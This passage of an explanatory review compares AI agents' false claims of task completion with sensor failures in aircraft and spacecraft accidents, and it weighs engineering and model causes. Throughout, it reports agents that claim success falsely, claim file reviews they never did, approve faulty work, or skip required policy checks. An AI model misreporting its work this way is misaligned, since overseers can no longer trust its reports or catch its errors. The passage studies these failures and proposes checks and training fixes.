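A target of 50% is far too low for most real work, but the table shows how sensitive the interval is to *p*. This sensitivity is a problem for agents because *p* changes with the model and the task. In Advani's data, the share of failures that ended in a false claim of success ranged from 13% to 79% across models on the same benchmark. At Anthropic, Rajasekaran moved his evaluator from every sprint to the end of the build after a change of model. A team would have to measure *p* again after each such change.

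Sensor failure rates can also be much less certain than they look. Boeing's estimate of the altimeter risk relied on pilots' reports, and pilots reported few of the false heights. At Buncefield, supervisors did not log the gauge's faults consistently. The engineering method existed in both cases, but the data it needed did not reach the people who could have used it.

A sensor measures one quantity, whereas an agent that reports "done" is judging that a situation meets a goal. To check that judgement, a verifier has to know the goal, observe the state and compare the two, and it can fail at any of these steps. Wang and colleagues note that ordinary integrity checks can show that a stored item is intact but not that it is right; an intact file may answer the wrong question.

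Even a correct final state may not show that a task is done. Cao and colleagues (2026), cited by Advani, examined runs that a customer-service benchmark had counted as successes and found that between 27% and 78% broke a required procedure, for example by skipping a policy check. Whether such a run is "done" depends on whether the company wanted only the result, such as a refund, or also the check before it. Li and colleagues argue that people or institutions must have the authority to set and revise such standards, even if machines apply them.

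The difference is one of degree, because two of the sensor accidents also involved a judgement. Mars Polar Lander's sensors measured the movement of a foot, and the software treated that movement as a landing. The autothrottle treated a low height, together with the flap setting and two other conditions, as a sign that the aircraft was about to touch down. In both cases an engineer could write down the full rule, which is rarely possible for a request such as "make the site look professional".

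Agent pipelines have a clear advantage because they can often read the state again with little effort. A command can show which commit a pull request contains, and a program can query a database for a refund. The lander, by contrast, had about two seconds between losing its engines and hitting the ground.

In the sensor cases, a second reading was easy to get. The right altimeter's height was already available on the aircraft, and the lander's software had fresh sensor readings every 10 milliseconds. Even readings this easy to get can go unused. Checking takes more effort when the goal is broader. Agent-as-a-Verifier needed tens of minutes to certify work that took about three minutes to produce.

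Asking an agent to confirm its own work also differs from taking a second sensor reading, because the model writes a new answer from much the same context, which may include its earlier false claim. Repeating an action can be risky too. Wang and colleagues point out that conventional systems make retries safe by giving each request a fixed label, so that a payment sent twice goes through only once. An agent that retries writes a new request, which may differ from the first and no longer match the label. It is therefore safer to check the account before retrying a payment.

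### An engineering fault, a model fault, or both

Cemri and colleagues come closest to treating the agent failures as ordinary engineering faults, since they stress how a pipeline organises its agents. The best argument for this view is that simple fixes can work in very different systems. Route Fifty's *Line of missing code doomed Mars spacecraft* (2000) reports that one line of code would have prevented the lander's false touchdown, and Anthropic's website agent improved once it could use a browser. On this view, a language model is an unreliable component like any other, and a designer should never let an irreversible step depend on its report alone.

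Engineering faults can be hard to avoid. Warwick, a journalist who covered the lander investigations, quotes their conclusion that the underlying cause was "inadequate software design and test". The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions* reports that the outside panel thought the failed missions were underfunded by about 30%. Pipelines face the same budget pressure on a smaller scale, because a check costs money on every run but visibly helps on only a few.

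The hardest case for the engineering view is Rajasekaran's early evaluator, which found real faults and approved the work anyway. Incorrect verification was also common among the single agents on ITBench.

Such failures support the view that the models are at fault. So does the file-review test by Smyth and colleagues, in which agents could have opened every file but often claimed a complete review without doing so. Tang and colleagues' hypothesis about training comes closest to this view. Anthropic also scores false completion claims as a property of each model.

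If the fault lies in training, correcting it there would help every pipeline that uses the model. Yang and colleagues propose scoring an agent's report separately from its work. An evaluator compares an accurate report, an exaggerated one and an overly cautious one on the same work. All three should get the same credit for the task but different scores for the report. The cautious version matters because an agent could otherwise avoid false claims by claiming nothing.

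Better training is unlikely to remove the need for checks. Even if only 1% of reports were false, a pipeline with ten independent subtasks would have an almost 10% chance of at least one false report. Engineers of sensor systems similarly assume that any sensor can fail.

Wang and colleagues combine the two explanations. They apply the established theory of dependable computing but argue that agents give some of its problems new forms, such as retries that change the request. Advani also combines them, finding that the share of false successes differed widely both between models and between settings. In aviation, too, the Dutch Safety Board found more than one cause, concluding that the flight 1951 accident "was the result of a convergence of circumstances" (quoted in Lacagnina 2010).

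The best argument for the combined view is that model quality and check quality affect each other. If 7% of reports are false and a check catches half of them, 3.5% get through. Halving the false reports and raising the catch rate to three-quarters would reduce that to about 0.9%. But the same check may catch a smaller share of a better model's false reports, even if there are fewer of them. The remaining mistakes are probably harder to notice, and Kim, Garg and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their errors.

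An experiment could separate the two influences by running several models through the same pipeline, with and without a check of the environment state. The studies described so far cover only parts of this design. The ChatDev experiment changed the workflow but used one model, while the ITBench study compared three models but not different workflows.
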